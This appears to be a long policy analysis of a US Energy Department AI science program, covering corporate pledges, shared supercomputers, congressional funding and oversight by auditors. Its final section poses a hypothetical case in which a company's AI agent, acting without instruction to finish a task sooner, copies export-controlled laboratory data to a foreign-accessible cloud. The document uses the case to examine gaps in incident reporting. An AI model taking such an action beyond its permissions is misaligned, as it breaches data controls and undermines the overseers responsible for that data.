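Under the department's rule for valuing in-kind contributions to research awards, a company uses its normal accounting methods and cannot claim more than fair market value for donated property or equipment. The rule covers cost sharing under the $293 million call, but not pledges to the Consortium.

The choice of method can change the figure a lot. Suppose a cloud company charges $4 for an hour on a chip that costs $1 to run. It could value a million donated hours at $4 million. The gift costs the company only about $1 million if the chips would otherwise have been idle, but the full $4 million if it has to turn away paying customers. Scientists get the same million hours in both cases, so they would learn more from the number of hours, the type of chip and the models available than from the dollar value.

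Researchers also need computing time to be available when they want to use their credits. "Credits are not capacity", Constantin wrote, because the companies sell the same machine time to commercial customers. Bloomberg had also noted that it was unclear how the companies would set aside computing for scientists. A researcher with credits might have to wait during a chip shortage unless the agreement guaranteed access.

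It is unclear whether the pledges are binding. The department described the July pledges as "committed partner support", but neither its announcement nor Wilkinson's report on the October pledges mentions a delivery schedule or penalty. Some companies may have signed enforceable agreements, since executing agreements is one of the Consortium's jobs. The rules for research awards are much firmer. A company's cost share must be verifiable when the team applies, and the department can check it during the project or when the award closes.

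### Supercomputers built with companies

Companies also supplied computers for the laboratories. In November 2026 the Department of Energy announced that Lux, which uses AMD chips and is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had come online in less than a year. The department called it the Mission's first AI supercomputer. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle are working with the department on two machines, Solstice and Equinox. Solstice is meant to become the department's largest supercomputer for scientific research. Constantin reported that Nvidia is also supporting other new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos.

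The department announced Lux, Solstice and Equinox in October 2025, the month before Trump signed the order. It had therefore chosen their suppliers before section 5(c) required standard partnership agreements and before the December memoranda.

A department official told Reuters at the time that the department would host the AMD machines at Oak Ridge, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The terms at Argonne may differ. Sharing a machine this way can get the department a new one sooner than waiting for Congress to fund a purchase, but it gives the department less control. The department can normally assign all the time on a supercomputer it owns, but on a shared machine the contract determines how much time scientists get and who has priority when both sides need it.

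Sharing a machine also complicates the choice of supplier. In an ordinary government purchase, officials usually compare bids on price and performance. When a company offers to pay for much of the machine, they also have to consider the value of the computing time the company would receive and of the electricity, space and staff the laboratory would provide. A machine that looks cheap to taxpayers could be a poor bargain if the company receives most of the useful hours.

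### Nvidia's four roles

OpenAI signed a memorandum in December and pledged $200 million in October. Nvidia's involvement is broader and shows more clearly how a company's interests could conflict. It signed a memorandum, made the largest pledge, supplies supercomputer technology and collaborates on several Phase II projects in quantum computing, fusion, particle accelerators and microelectronics.

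Each of Nvidia's roles makes sense by itself. The company has worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades, and its engineers can help researchers use its chips efficiently. Problems arise when what the company learns or gives in one role affects a decision about another.

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between Nvidia and AMD for its next supercomputer. Many of its researchers have used free Nvidia computing for two years, and Nvidia engineers have helped them adapt their software, some of which would have to be rewritten if the laboratory changed suppliers. The officials making the choice also know that Nvidia has promised $1 billion to American science. They could choose Nvidia for sound technical reasons, but part of its advantage would have come from its donations.

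In microelectronics, a company on a chip-design team could see early results that would help it improve its own products. The project agreement can limit how the company uses confidential data, but it is harder to stop its engineers from applying general lessons they learned.

The sample award agreement addresses some of these conflicts. Each recipient must have a policy that covers the financial interests of key staff and the interests of the organization as a whole. It must also disclose actual or potential conflicts to the department and develop a plan with the department to manage them. These rules suit conflicts within a project, but they would not necessarily cover a donor that is also bidding to supply a laboratory's next computer, because the donation and the bid are outside the award. AMD, which supplied Lux and made the second-largest pledge, could face similar conflicts.

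### Favoritism, dependence and the case for partnership

Some of the publicity around the pledges invites suspicion of favoritism. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump was due to give the National Medal of Science at the October summit to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and xAI founder Elon Musk. Michael Dell was due to receive the National Medal of Technology and Innovation. All five are associated with companies that signed memoranda, and Nvidia, AMD and Google had made some of the largest pledges announced that day.

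Giving honors and announcing donations at the same event makes it harder for the public to see them as separate decisions. It could also put pressure on other companies to donate. The timing does not show that anyone exchanged a pledge for a medal, and several of the recipients had long records in computing that could justify the honor.

Microsoft's experience that day suggests that partners could not count on protection. Hours before the summit, where its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was a guest of honor, the vice president and the labor secretary suspended Microsoft from a program that lets employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency. They cited alleged fraud. Microsoft had signed one of the December memoranda, but this evidently did not prevent the suspension. The episode also shows how much large companies have at stake in their relations with the government, so they may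 see a donation as a way to build goodwill even if officials never offer a favor in return.

The department has strong practical reasons to work with these companies. Its scientists lack computing power, and private companies built the most capable general AI models. Congress might not fund the purchase of equivalent tools, and building them could take years. Partners can also bring problems and data from industry, which matters for work no laboratory can complete alone, such as nuclear construction. The department has spread its agreements among competing suppliers, and the Platform lets researchers choose between commercial and government models.

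That variety makes favoritism toward a single company less likely, and the main funding competition was open to organizations outside the Consortium. Dependence on a company is harder to avoid. A biology team might spend three years using donated credits to build research software around one company's model. When the credits ran out, the team would have to pay commercial prices or rebuild the software for another model. If the company withdrew the model before then, the team might also struggle to reproduce its earlier results.

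The department could reduce this risk by testing important software on a second model before the credits expire, and by keeping copies of model weights where a company allows it. Its "architecture-agnostic" condition is consistent with these steps. Applying that condition would require project budgets to include time and money for switching suppliers, even while the first supplier's service is free.

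## December 2025 to December 2026: what Congress did about the law and the money

Congress can give the Mission dedicated funding and legal duties that outlast the president who ordered it. An authorization act sets up a program and assigns responsibilities, and an appropriations act provides the money, usually for one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September). By late November 2026, Congress had passed neither an authorization act for the Mission nor a full-year budget for fiscal 2027.

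Members of both parties supported the Mission's aims. The disagreements were mainly about how much to spend, where the money should come from, and what would happen to other research.

### The hearing of 10 December 2025

The House Science Committee questioned Darío Gil 16 days after Trump signed the order. The committee oversees the Energy Department's research and writes authorization bills for it, but does not set the budget.

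Gil argued for speed, saying "We just have to act like our lives depend on it," according to Zhang. He told members that AI models were already 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems at some tasks, and that the country could not accept a rival adopting them first. These speedups apply to particular computations, and a whole project speeds up much less. If simulation takes a tenth of a project's time, making it instant would shorten the project by only 10 percent.

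Republican members asked mostly about management. Jeff Hurd of Colorado asked about the timetable, and Gil did not give one, although the department's stated aim was to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Scott Franklin of Florida asked whether the Mission would duplicate work at other agencies. Gil answered that those agencies had approached the department to avoid duplication. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, credited the July 2025 budget law with helping to start the Mission, since it had paid for some of the awards the department announced that day.

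Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the Mission but said the administration was undermining it by terminating billions of dollars in grants, firing scientists, and proposing to cut the Office of Science, the Department of Energy's main funder of basic research. Zhang reported her figure for the cut as 7 percent, but the department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* shows a proposed cut of 13.9 percent, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion.

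Members of Congress can struggle to get more information from an official after a hearing. In October 2026, House Science Committee Democrats accused Energy Secretary Chris Wright of evading questions from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat (*Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*, 2026). Her questions were about canceled awards in general, not the Mission. As a member of the minority party, she could not issue a subpoena on her own.

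### The GENESIS Act and the case for a statute

Soon after the order, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act to write the order into law. *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, quotes him as saying that the bill would let the national laboratories combine AI, scientific data and researchers in "a unified system".

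Codifying the order would make the Mission harder to end, but a statute that repeated the order word for word would keep the gaps in the order's system of checks. The table compares the order with such a statute and with changes Congress could make.

| Subject | Under the order | If a statute copied the order | What Congress could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Any president can revoke it | Only a new law can repeal it | An end date, so that Congress must review it |
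| Deadlines | The President enforces them | They become legal duties | A duty to tell Congress about missed deadlines |
| Annual report | Goes to the President | Still goes to the President | Delivery to Congress, and publication |
| Money | None | None | An authorized amount for several years |
| Weapons laboratories | Gil cannot direct them | Gil still cannot direct them | Clear rules for sharing their computers |
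| Release of AI models | No assigned decision-maker | No assigned decision-maker | A named official and a required test |

The 2024 Senate bill for the Biden administration's AI program included yearly funding and work on AI risks, so it went much further than a bill that only copied the Genesis Mission order would.

Congress had not enacted a codifying law by June 2026, when Gil told Axios that he was having "very active discussions" about one with members of both parties in the House and Senate. Kennedy's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though he could reintroduce it.

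Gil's argument for a law is mainly about time. He calls the Mission a "decade-long endeavor", and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A laboratory that hires staff or redesigns its experiments around the Platform needs some confidence that the next president will continue the program. Support from both parties matters because a law passed by one party is easier for the other to undo when it takes power.

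A statute would also have drawbacks for the department. Officials can change an internal plan in a week, but correcting a bad deadline or an outdated list of priorities in a statute requires another act of Congress. Members would probably add conditions during negotiations, including some that favor laboratories in their states. Gil seems willing to accept these drawbacks. He told Wilkinson in November that he had been giving committees demonstrations and "technical assistance", the usual term for agency advice on draft legislation.

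Lawmakers from both parties acted more quickly on another new program in the department, its fusion office. In the week of the December hearing, they introduced bills in the House and Senate to write the office into law.

### The $1.2 billion request

On 20 November 2025, four days before Trump signed the order, the department announced two new offices, one for fusion and one for artificial intelligence and quantum computing. It announced them in a two-paragraph press release and a new organization chart. Cho (2025), in *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, reported that scientists were concerned the new offices could take over parts of the Office of Science. One observer feared that the Office of Science would be left with whatever the White House cared about least. A former senior manager at the office told Cho that the change might be "performative", but that the office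 was losing influence anyway. Gil told the House committee in December that the new offices would complement basic research.

Congress rejected the proposed cut to the Office of Science in the fiscal 2026 spending law, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts the office's budget at $8.25 billion, while Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) gives $8.4 billion. Both figures are slightly higher than the previous year's budget.

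In its fiscal 2027 request, sent to Congress on 3 April 2026, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Office of AI and Quantum, which would oversee the Mission. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the money would fund the operation of the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers, upgrades to the laboratories' infrastructure, and work toward useful quantum computers.

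The request gives some idea of what the public still has to pay for when companies provide much of the hardware, but the department did not separate supercomputer costs from quantum costs in the figures Zhang reported.

Congress had already provided the $1.2 billion in the 2021 infrastructure law for "hydrogen hubs", regional projects to produce and use hydrogen fuel, and the department had not yet committed it. Because the administration proposed to move existing funds, it left the sum out of the department's headline budget, which made the Mission look cheaper. The transfer would also have been a one-time source of money for some costs that recur every year, such as running a supercomputer, so the department would have needed another source later.

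The same request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. Research would have taken a much larger percentage cut, because the office also pays for construction and for running large facilities. According to figures published by the Association of American Universities (AAU), funding for the office's major research programs would have fallen by $890 million, or 34 percent, with only fusion spared.

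Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, made a similar point about other agencies. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), he welcomed the Mission's research awards but worried about a proposed 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation. The foundation funded much of the early research behind today's AI. The cut would also make it harder for the foundation to keep its later pledge to the Mission.

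### What the two committees offered instead

The appropriations committees of both chambers turned down the $1.2 billion. Their decisions can still change in negotiations over a final law.

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill on 22 May 2026. The bill has no account for the Office of AI and Quantum and gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion, nearly $1.4 billion more than the administration wanted. The committee also declined to fund the separate fusion office.

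The committee was probably not voting against the Mission itself. It also left out a $3.5 billion transfer of infrastructure money to coal, gas, nuclear and other power plants, so it may have objected to how the administration wanted to raise the money as much as to the purpose. Villafranca found that the report accompanying the bill supported the Mission and requested more detail on its cost and infrastructure needs. The committee had good reason to ask, because it had just received a request for at least $1 billion that included no new money.

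The Senate took much longer. AIP's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that the Republican-led appropriations committee released five draft bills on 12 November, more than a month into the fiscal year. Wilkinson found that the explanatory statement for the Energy Department's bill capped funding for Mission work at roughly $467.8 million across three of the department's offices.

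The Senate figure is a ceiling, so the department may receive or spend less. It is about 39 percent of $1.2 billion, but the $1.2 billion was for a new office that would run supercomputers, while the Senate figure covers Mission-related work more broadly.

In the mission's first year, the department announced $320 million for early projects and opened a competition worth about $294 million, for a total of about $614 million. The Senate ceiling is about three-quarters of that. It may not force a one-quarter cut, because some of the awards run for three years. But the department also can no longer make new commitments from the 2025 budget law's money for AI in science, which expired in September 2026.

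Because the Mission's money is spread across several offices' accounts, each office keeps some say over its share, and anyone who wants the total has to decide which projects to include and add up their funding. The Senate's ceiling would at least require the department to calculate that total. A single account would show Congress and the public what the Mission costs and give Gil one budget to manage, but it would also give opponents a single line to cut.

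### How far the conditions would bind the department

Appropriations committees write bills, which become law if Congress passes them and the President signs them. They also write a report or explanatory statement to accompany each bill, with instructions to agencies. These instructions, known as report language, are not law by themselves.

In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that instructions in committee reports do not create legal requirements for how an agency spends a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children in the Southwest and moved its staff to a nationwide effort. Congress had funded the agency with a lump sum and had never named the program in a spending act. The Court held that judges could not review the agency's choice.

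Agencies usually follow report language anyway, because the same committees write the next year's budget. Nobody could sue Wright for ignoring the House committee's request for cost details, but he would then have a harder time asking for $1.2 billion again.

Congress can also make part of a report binding by referring to it in the bill. Section 301 of the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9022* (2026) does this with the report's table of programs and amounts. If the bill became law, the department would have to spend the listed amounts on the listed programs. Money listed for nuclear physics, for example, could fund a Mission project only if the project was in nuclear physics.

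The section would let the department raise or lower a program's funding by up to $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less, without approval. The limit would be $3 million for a program with $30 million and $5 million for a program with $200 million. Larger changes would need approval from both appropriations committees at least 30 days ahead. The department could not use any such change to start a new program. A separate clause would bar it from requesting proposals for a program that Congress had not funded.

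Section 301 would also require the department to notify the committees three business days before making or publicly announcing an "other transaction" agreement of $1 million or more. That would cover the Mission's large Phase II awards.

The smaller Phase I awards fall below the threshold. The bill requires a quarterly report on grants under $1 million, but read literally, that clause would not cover a small award made as an other transaction. The committees might therefore receive no routine notice of most of the teams the department selected in July 2026. Congress could close this gap by adding other transactions to the clause.

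Wright could waive any of these rules if following them would pose "a substantial risk to human health, the environment, welfare, or national security". The administration often describes the Mission as part of a contest with China, so he might be tempted to cite national security. He would have to explain the risk to the committees within three days of the activity.

Congress has put similar limits on the department's spending for years. The limits in the House bill would apply only to fiscal 2027, and only if the final law included them.

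### The dispute over research grants

In spring 2026 some scientists complained that the Mission was taking money from ordinary research. The amounts are hard to establish. Detailed figures appear in two posts for Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants and promoted its services in both posts. The company benefits when researchers worry about funding, so its figures need independent confirmation.

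Almeida wrote in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (2026) that each Office of Science program expected to give up 10 percent of its budget to the Mission. The effect would be worst in nuclear physics, where running accelerators and other facilities took more than half of the $866 million budget. Funding for the program's research grants had already fallen 18 percent to about $196 million, and roughly a third of the grants were due to expire during the year. Almeida wrote that nuclear physicists had calculated the program would have no money left to renew them.

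The arithmetic works only if grants bear the whole loss. Ten percent of $866 million is about $87 million, more than the roughly $65 million that a third of the grants would cost. If the program cut its grant money by only 10 percent, or about $20 million, it could still renew around two-thirds of the expiring grants. The outcome would therefore depend on how much the program could save on its facilities, many of whose costs are fixed.

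Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, claimed more broadly that the department was moving nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget, or about $840 million, into Mission grants. The $294 million competition Griffin described is only 3.5 percent of that budget. Adding the earlier $320 million brings the share to about 7 percent, and some of that money came from the 2025 budget law and never belonged to the office's regular programs. The 10 percent figure looks too high for the office as a whole, though individual programs may have lost that much to the Mission.

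IFP found that most of the Mission's award money came from the Department of Energy's regular budget, and some of the ongoing work drew on Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds, which laboratories set aside for projects of their own choosing. The department also lists seven Office of Science programs, including nuclear physics, as participants in the competition. Congress had kept the office's budget almost flat. When a new program draws on a flat budget, other work has to shrink unless the same researchers and projects move into the new program.

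Gil disputed the reports of diversion in his November 2026 interview with Zhang. His denial and the scientists' complaint could both be accurate, because "diverting" can mean two things. It could mean that the department spends money Congress listed for nuclear physics on something else, such as materials science. Under a rule like section 301, a transfer of $87 million would need the committees' approval. It could also mean that the nuclear physics program keeps all its money but awards more of it to projects that use AI. This would probably comply with the spending table, and Gil could fairly call the result nuclear physics research, but a professor whose experiment did not involve AI would still lose a grant.

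There is a good argument for the second kind of change. Funding agencies often revise their priorities, and a physicist who can analyze data far faster with AI may produce more for the same money. But AI models also need new measurements to learn from, and many come from experiments that ordinary grants support. Almeida warned that cutting such work too far would leave the Mission with old data, a risk that does not depend on the disputed figures.

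The department could settle much of the argument by publishing what each program contributed to the Mission and how many expiring grants it renewed, compared with earlier years. The House committee's request for program costs could reveal each program's contribution.

Science organizations have mostly asked for more money for both core research and the Mission. In September 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and the national laboratories, urged the administration to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028. Its top recommendation was an extra $400 million for core research, though it asked for a larger increase, $600 million, for a group of national efforts that includes the Mission. It also suggested using up to $5 billion in unspent or supplemental funds for AI, quantum computing, fusion and laboratory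 upgrades. The administration had also chosen to take its $1.2 billion from unspent money from earlier years, so the coalition's proposal could meet the same resistance in Congress.

### The 11 December deadline

Since 1 October 2026 the department has run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding at fiscal 2026 levels. It expires at midnight on 11 December. When Wilkinson wrote on 23 November, Congress was about to take a week off, which left less than two weeks to agree on a full-year budget.

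Another stopgap would let existing Mission projects continue but would not provide the $1.2 billion. Stopgap laws also usually prevent agencies from starting new activities. If funding lapsed, the laboratories could probably keep working for a while on money they had already received, because their staff work for contractors. Federal officials who approve awards and payments might have to stop work sooner.

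A delay into January would also change who negotiates. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) noted that Democrats will lead the next Senate. They would write the Senate's spending bills and control its committee hearings and subpoenas. Ross's comments in December 2025 suggest that a Democratic majority could support the Mission, provided the administration stopped cutting the research around it. Straight after his November interview with Wilkinson, Gil went to Capitol Hill to ask for more than the Senate draft allows.

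## November 2026: the annual report and who can check the Mission

Section 6 contains the order's only regular reporting requirement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had to report on the Mission by 24 November 2026, a year after Trump signed the order, and must report every year after that. The report goes to the President "through" the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

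It is unclear whether Wright met the first deadline. By early December there was no sign that the department or the White House had published the report or announced its submission. Section 6 requires neither, so he may still have submitted it on time. On the due date the department published a fact sheet about the Mission's first year, which is the closest public substitute for now.

### The six required subjects

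The table paraphrases the six subjects in the Federal Register text and gives examples of what Wright could leave out of each.

| Subject | What the report must describe | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its operational status and capabilities | Security breaches and failures |
| Integration | Progress in connecting the laboratories and other federal research partners, including shared computers, data and facilities | Which laboratory or agency held back, and why |
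| Users | The status of "user engagement", including student researchers and training | Whom the department refused |
| Research | Efforts and outcomes, including measurable advances, publications and prototypes | What each result cost |
| Partnerships | Scope and outcomes, including joint projects and commercialization | The terms that companies received |
| Needs | Any new authority or help from other agencies that the Mission requires | Why existing powers fell short |

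Wright could cover all six subjects in a short, accurate report. It might say, for example (these figures are invented), that the Platform connects 17 laboratories and has 2,000 users, including 300 students. It might add that their work led to 150 papers and three prototypes, that 70 organizations are partners, and that the department wants a new law. Trump would learn how large the Mission had become, but not how much it had spent, whether an intruder had copied a dataset, whether a faulty AI model had delayed a team by six months, how many applicants the department had turned away, or what a company got in return for its computing time.

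A candid Secretary could include all of this, because a serious breach would affect the Platform's "operational status" and refusals are arguably part of "user engagement". But Wright decides what to include, and he runs the program he is reporting on.

Section 6 also sets no target for Wright to report against. The department aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7 percent growth a year at a steady pace. The first report would have been a natural place for a baseline and a first estimate. He can satisfy the requirement for "measurable scientific advances" by listing discoveries, even if scientists would have made many of them without the Mission.

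IFP suggested a more informative exercise, in which the department would compare how well the Mission's large research teams had worked under a laboratory, a company or a university once the awards ended. It also thought Congress should see "a clear spend plan" before providing more money. Leaving spending out of section 6 is partly excusable because the budget office already sees the department's accounts. People outside the executive branch do not have that access, which is one reason the House appropriations committee asked for cost details separately.

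### Two officials between the Secretary and the President

The order does not define "through". In government paperwork it usually means the named officials read a document before it reaches the recipient and can add comments or ask for changes.

Kratsios shares leadership of the Mission, so he is not a neutral reader. In July the White House had him announce the agencies' contributions. Parts of the report concern his own work, especially other agencies' progress in joining the Platform and the help the Mission still needs from them. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had not supplied data, for example, Wright might want to report that the council Kratsios uses to coordinate agencies had failed to obtain it. Kratsios would read that criticism before Trump did. The order gives Kratsios no power to remove it, but Wright needs his cooperation and might soften the criticism in advance.

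The budget office has a similar interest in the sixth subject. Darío Gil, who directs the Mission, wants Congress to provide more money and pass a law establishing the Mission. If Wright put those requests in the report, they would go through the budget office, which decides what the department may formally ask Congress for. The office is well placed to test whether the department needs more money, but it also has reasons to prefer a report without expensive recommendations.

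Both officials know the subject, so their comments could make the report more accurate. The order does not also assign a reviewer who has no stake in the program, such as the department's inspector general.

### The fact sheet of 24 November

The Department of Energy's one-year fact sheet opens with a summary of the Mission and its first-year milestones. Measured against section 6, the summary covers the size of the effort best.

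| Section 6 subject | In the summary | How far it answers the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A description of its purpose; the first supercomputer is running | Partly, since a new machine does not show how well the whole system works |
| Integration | 20 agencies take part | Partly, without showing who shares data or computers |
| Users | 369 institutions have projects; training is one of three "pillars" | Barely, with no count of users or students |
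| Research | 297 projects on a list of 33 challenges | Efforts but not outcomes |
| Partnerships | $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing | Scope but not outcomes |
| Needs | Nothing | Not at all |

Further down, the department described the large nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory and the grid model GridFM 2.0. Both descriptions cover what the teams will do, which is reasonable because the department had selected the projects only four months earlier. These examples give little information about what the Mission discovered in its first year, though the department has reported some results elsewhere, such as the molecules that capture terbium.

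Other public sources fill some gaps. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported that in October the department announced a new graduate fellowship program and $96 million for early-career researchers. Both relate to the training part of the third subject, though the funding figure doesn't show how many students use the Platform. Gil's interviews address the sixth subject more directly than the fact sheet's summary does. He told Wilkinson in November that funding limited the Mission's impact.

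Public figures can also be hard to compare. In July the department counted 63 members in the Genesis Mission Consortium, the Mission's body for outside partners, or 41 without the department's own laboratories and sites. In November Gil put membership at around 70. The Consortium added about seven members in those four months if his figure includes the laboratories and sites, and nearly 30 if it doesn't. The fact sheet describes the March funding competition as covering "21 challenges", but it covered 17 of the official challenges and four technical needs of the Platform.

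An annual report with fixed definitions would make such comparisons easier if someone published it. The fact sheet is less useful for this. Its web page dates from 25 July 2026, and the department revised it for the anniversary, so anyone tracking changes from year to year should keep a copy.

### The inspector general

The department's inspector general has the widest access of any outside check. By law, the office can examine the department's programs and records and reports to Congress twice a year, and the Secretary may not stop its audits. Its independence is limited because the President can remove an inspector general after notifying Congress. In December 2025, the department had only an acting inspector general.

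That month's Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) came out 23 days after the order. It does not mention the Mission, but it covers several weaknesses in the systems on which the Mission depends:

- The department needed a "comprehensive governance framework" for developing and using AI. Officials were still preparing an AI strategy and compliance plan.
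- It had no central structure for overseeing cybersecurity risks across all its sites or for collecting security data in real time.
- Officials were concerned that lines of authority were unclear. Some sites took cybersecurity instructions from the local federal office that oversees them but not from the department's chief information officer.
- Some contractors were still checking their security against outdated requirements, often because nobody had paid for the new ones.

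These findings matter for section 3(b) of the order, which makes Wright responsible for the Platform's security. The Platform joins laboratories that have long managed security locally, and some of their officials had resisted central direction as "unfunded mandates". A weakness at one laboratory could expose data held at another. The department was working on the problem and had set up an office to build a central view of its cybersecurity data. The findings are a year old, so they are better evidence of security when the Mission began than of the Platform's security now.

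Staffing is also a concern. The inspector general found that the department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. Federal employees check the contractors who do most of the laboratories' work, and the Mission gave those employees new agreements and awards to oversee. Because most of the work is done by contractors, the laboratories did not lose a matching number of scientists.

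No published audit of the Mission appears to exist. Reports from the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General in March 2026 covered subjects such as home energy rebates and conflicts of interest in the loan program. One covered the department's exposure to supply-chain risks in information technology, a danger that section 3(b) also mentions.

The inspector general's cleared staff can examine classified work. Smith (2024), in *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence*, reported on an audit of how the department was bringing AI into its intelligence operations. The auditors recommended that the department attend to funding and to officials' AI training. The same office could therefore examine the Mission's nuclear weapons projects, though it might have to give Congress the details in a classified report and publish only a summary.

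### Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually begins an audit because a congressional committee requests one or a law requires it. It has already examined problems similar to those the Mission could face. Bloomberg Government's *Energy Department Lacks Clean Energy Oversight, Watchdog Says* (2026) described GAO's review of an Energy Department office created to manage $27 billion in clean energy projects. GAO found that staff losses in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The Mission has a much smaller budget, but it also depends on federal staff to monitor many new awards.

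GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. The law makes exceptions, including for records on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. The President or the budget director can also block a lawsuit over some internal records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. In principle, the budget director could receive Wright's annual report and later help keep it from GAO. For classified work outside these exceptions, GAO can use staff with security clearances and give Congress a classified version of its findings.

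An audit would also create a public record that section 6 does not. *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, which the Department of Energy submits to Congress with its annual budget request, lists open recommendations from GAO and the inspector general. A 2019 law requires the department to describe what it has done about each one. If GAO recommended better vetting of the Platform's users, for example, Congress could see every year whether the department had acted. Section 6 requires no such follow-up on Wright's own recommendations.

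IFP's July study is the fullest outside review of the Mission so far. As a think tank, IFP has no right to inspect records, and it relied largely on what the department had made public. For national security projects, IFP raised the possibility of setting goals that officials could report to members of Congress in classified briefings. This would let Congress judge work that the public cannot see, although members could say little about what they had learned.

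### Freedom-of-information requests and the rules on AI

Anyone can request the annual report under the Freedom of Information Act. The Energy Department is the best place to ask. The Act probably doesn't cover Kratsios in his role as an adviser to the President, but it does cover the science office he also directs. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and the requester can sue if it refuses.

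The department could plausibly refuse, because the Act lets agencies withhold privileged communications with the President. That privilege can cover a whole document, including pages with nothing sensitive. A requester might do better to ask for the information behind the report, such as monthly user counts, the number of rejected applicants or the text of a particular agreement. The department would hold these records whether or not Trump received a report, so the privilege is less likely to apply.

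Other exemptions would still cover classified information, nuclear weapons information and companies' confidential commercial information. For most other records, the Department of Energy must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Some material is available without a request, such as the department's March slides about the Platform, which it posted among meeting papers on the Office of Science's website.

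Federal rules on AI apply to little of the Mission. A 2020 executive order, also signed by Trump, requires agencies to publish lists of how they use AI, but it exempts AI research and national security systems, and most of the Mission falls into one of those two groups. The budget office's testing rules for "high-impact" AI would also cover few of the Mission's systems.

### An incident: an agent copies a dataset

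Suppose a company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) has permission to use a laboratory's unpublished data on advanced alloys. The data are subject to export controls and must stay on the laboratory's computers. To finish a simulation sooner, and without instructions from any employee, the agent copies the data to the company's commercial cloud, where engineers in another country can open the files.

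Section 5(c)(iii) requires Wright to set data and cybersecurity standards for partners, and the copying would presumably violate them. But the order does not require anyone to report the incident, whether the company to the laboratory or Wright to Kratsios or Trump. Wright could mention it in the next annual report, perhaps 11 months later, or leave it out. The vetting rule in section 5(c)(iv) covers "users and collaborators". If the agent worked through an employee's account, the department might have vetted the employee but not the agent.

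Other law and contracts fill much of this gap. The company may be the only one that knows about an incident at first, and its agreement with the laboratory mainly determines whether and how fast it must notify the laboratory. Once the laboratory finds out, its contract and the department's cybersecurity directives require it to report the incident. The inspector general's findings suggest that the chief information officer could learn of the incident late, because a laboratory that takes direction only from its local federal office might send the report there.

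The Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines an incident to include a violation of "acceptable use policies", so the copying counts even though the agent logged in with valid credentials. Under the Act, the department must then notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that collects such reports. Federal guidance has generally required this within one hour after an agency's security team confirms an incident. Where appropriate, the department must also notify its inspector general and law enforcement.

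Congress would hear promptly only if the department judged the incident to be "major", in which case the department would have to inform several committees within seven days. Under the budget office's guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence, or if it involves a breach of personal data on at least 100,000 people. An incident involving a single set of alloy measurements might not qualify, and would then probably be reported to Congress only as part of the department's yearly total.

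The content of the dataset changes who else must learn of the incident.

| Data that the agent copied | Additional notice |
|---|---|
| Export-controlled alloy data | The Commerce Department encourages the company to report a violation but generally does not require it |
| Patient records from Veterans Affairs | Veterans Affairs, and usually the patients within 60 days of discovery |
| Classified nuclear weapons information | The department's security officials; the two armed services committees, within 30 days of the department's finding a loss, if Wright considers significant harm to national security likely |

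Incidents on classified systems also follow a separate reporting route, to an office the President designates. The public would be least likely to hear about these incidents. The committees responsible for nuclear weapons, however, might learn more about them than other committees would about the alloy data.

A company in this position may face several reporting rules at once. FedScoop reported that GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity rules requiring written reports and found that 80 overlapped with others. But the rules in this example mainly cover what data the agent copied, who could read it and how much harm followed. They do not clearly require the company to explain why the agent ignored its limits, or to warn other laboratories that use the same agent, so a second laboratory could give it access the next day.

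Wright could close that gap without a new law. Section 5(c)(i) already requires him to develop standard agreements for partners. Those agreements could require companies to report within 24 hours any action an agent takes outside its permissions, and to keep the agent's logs. The department could then suspend the agent across the Platform while engineers looked for the cause.

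## The order as a precedent, set beside earlier state technology projects

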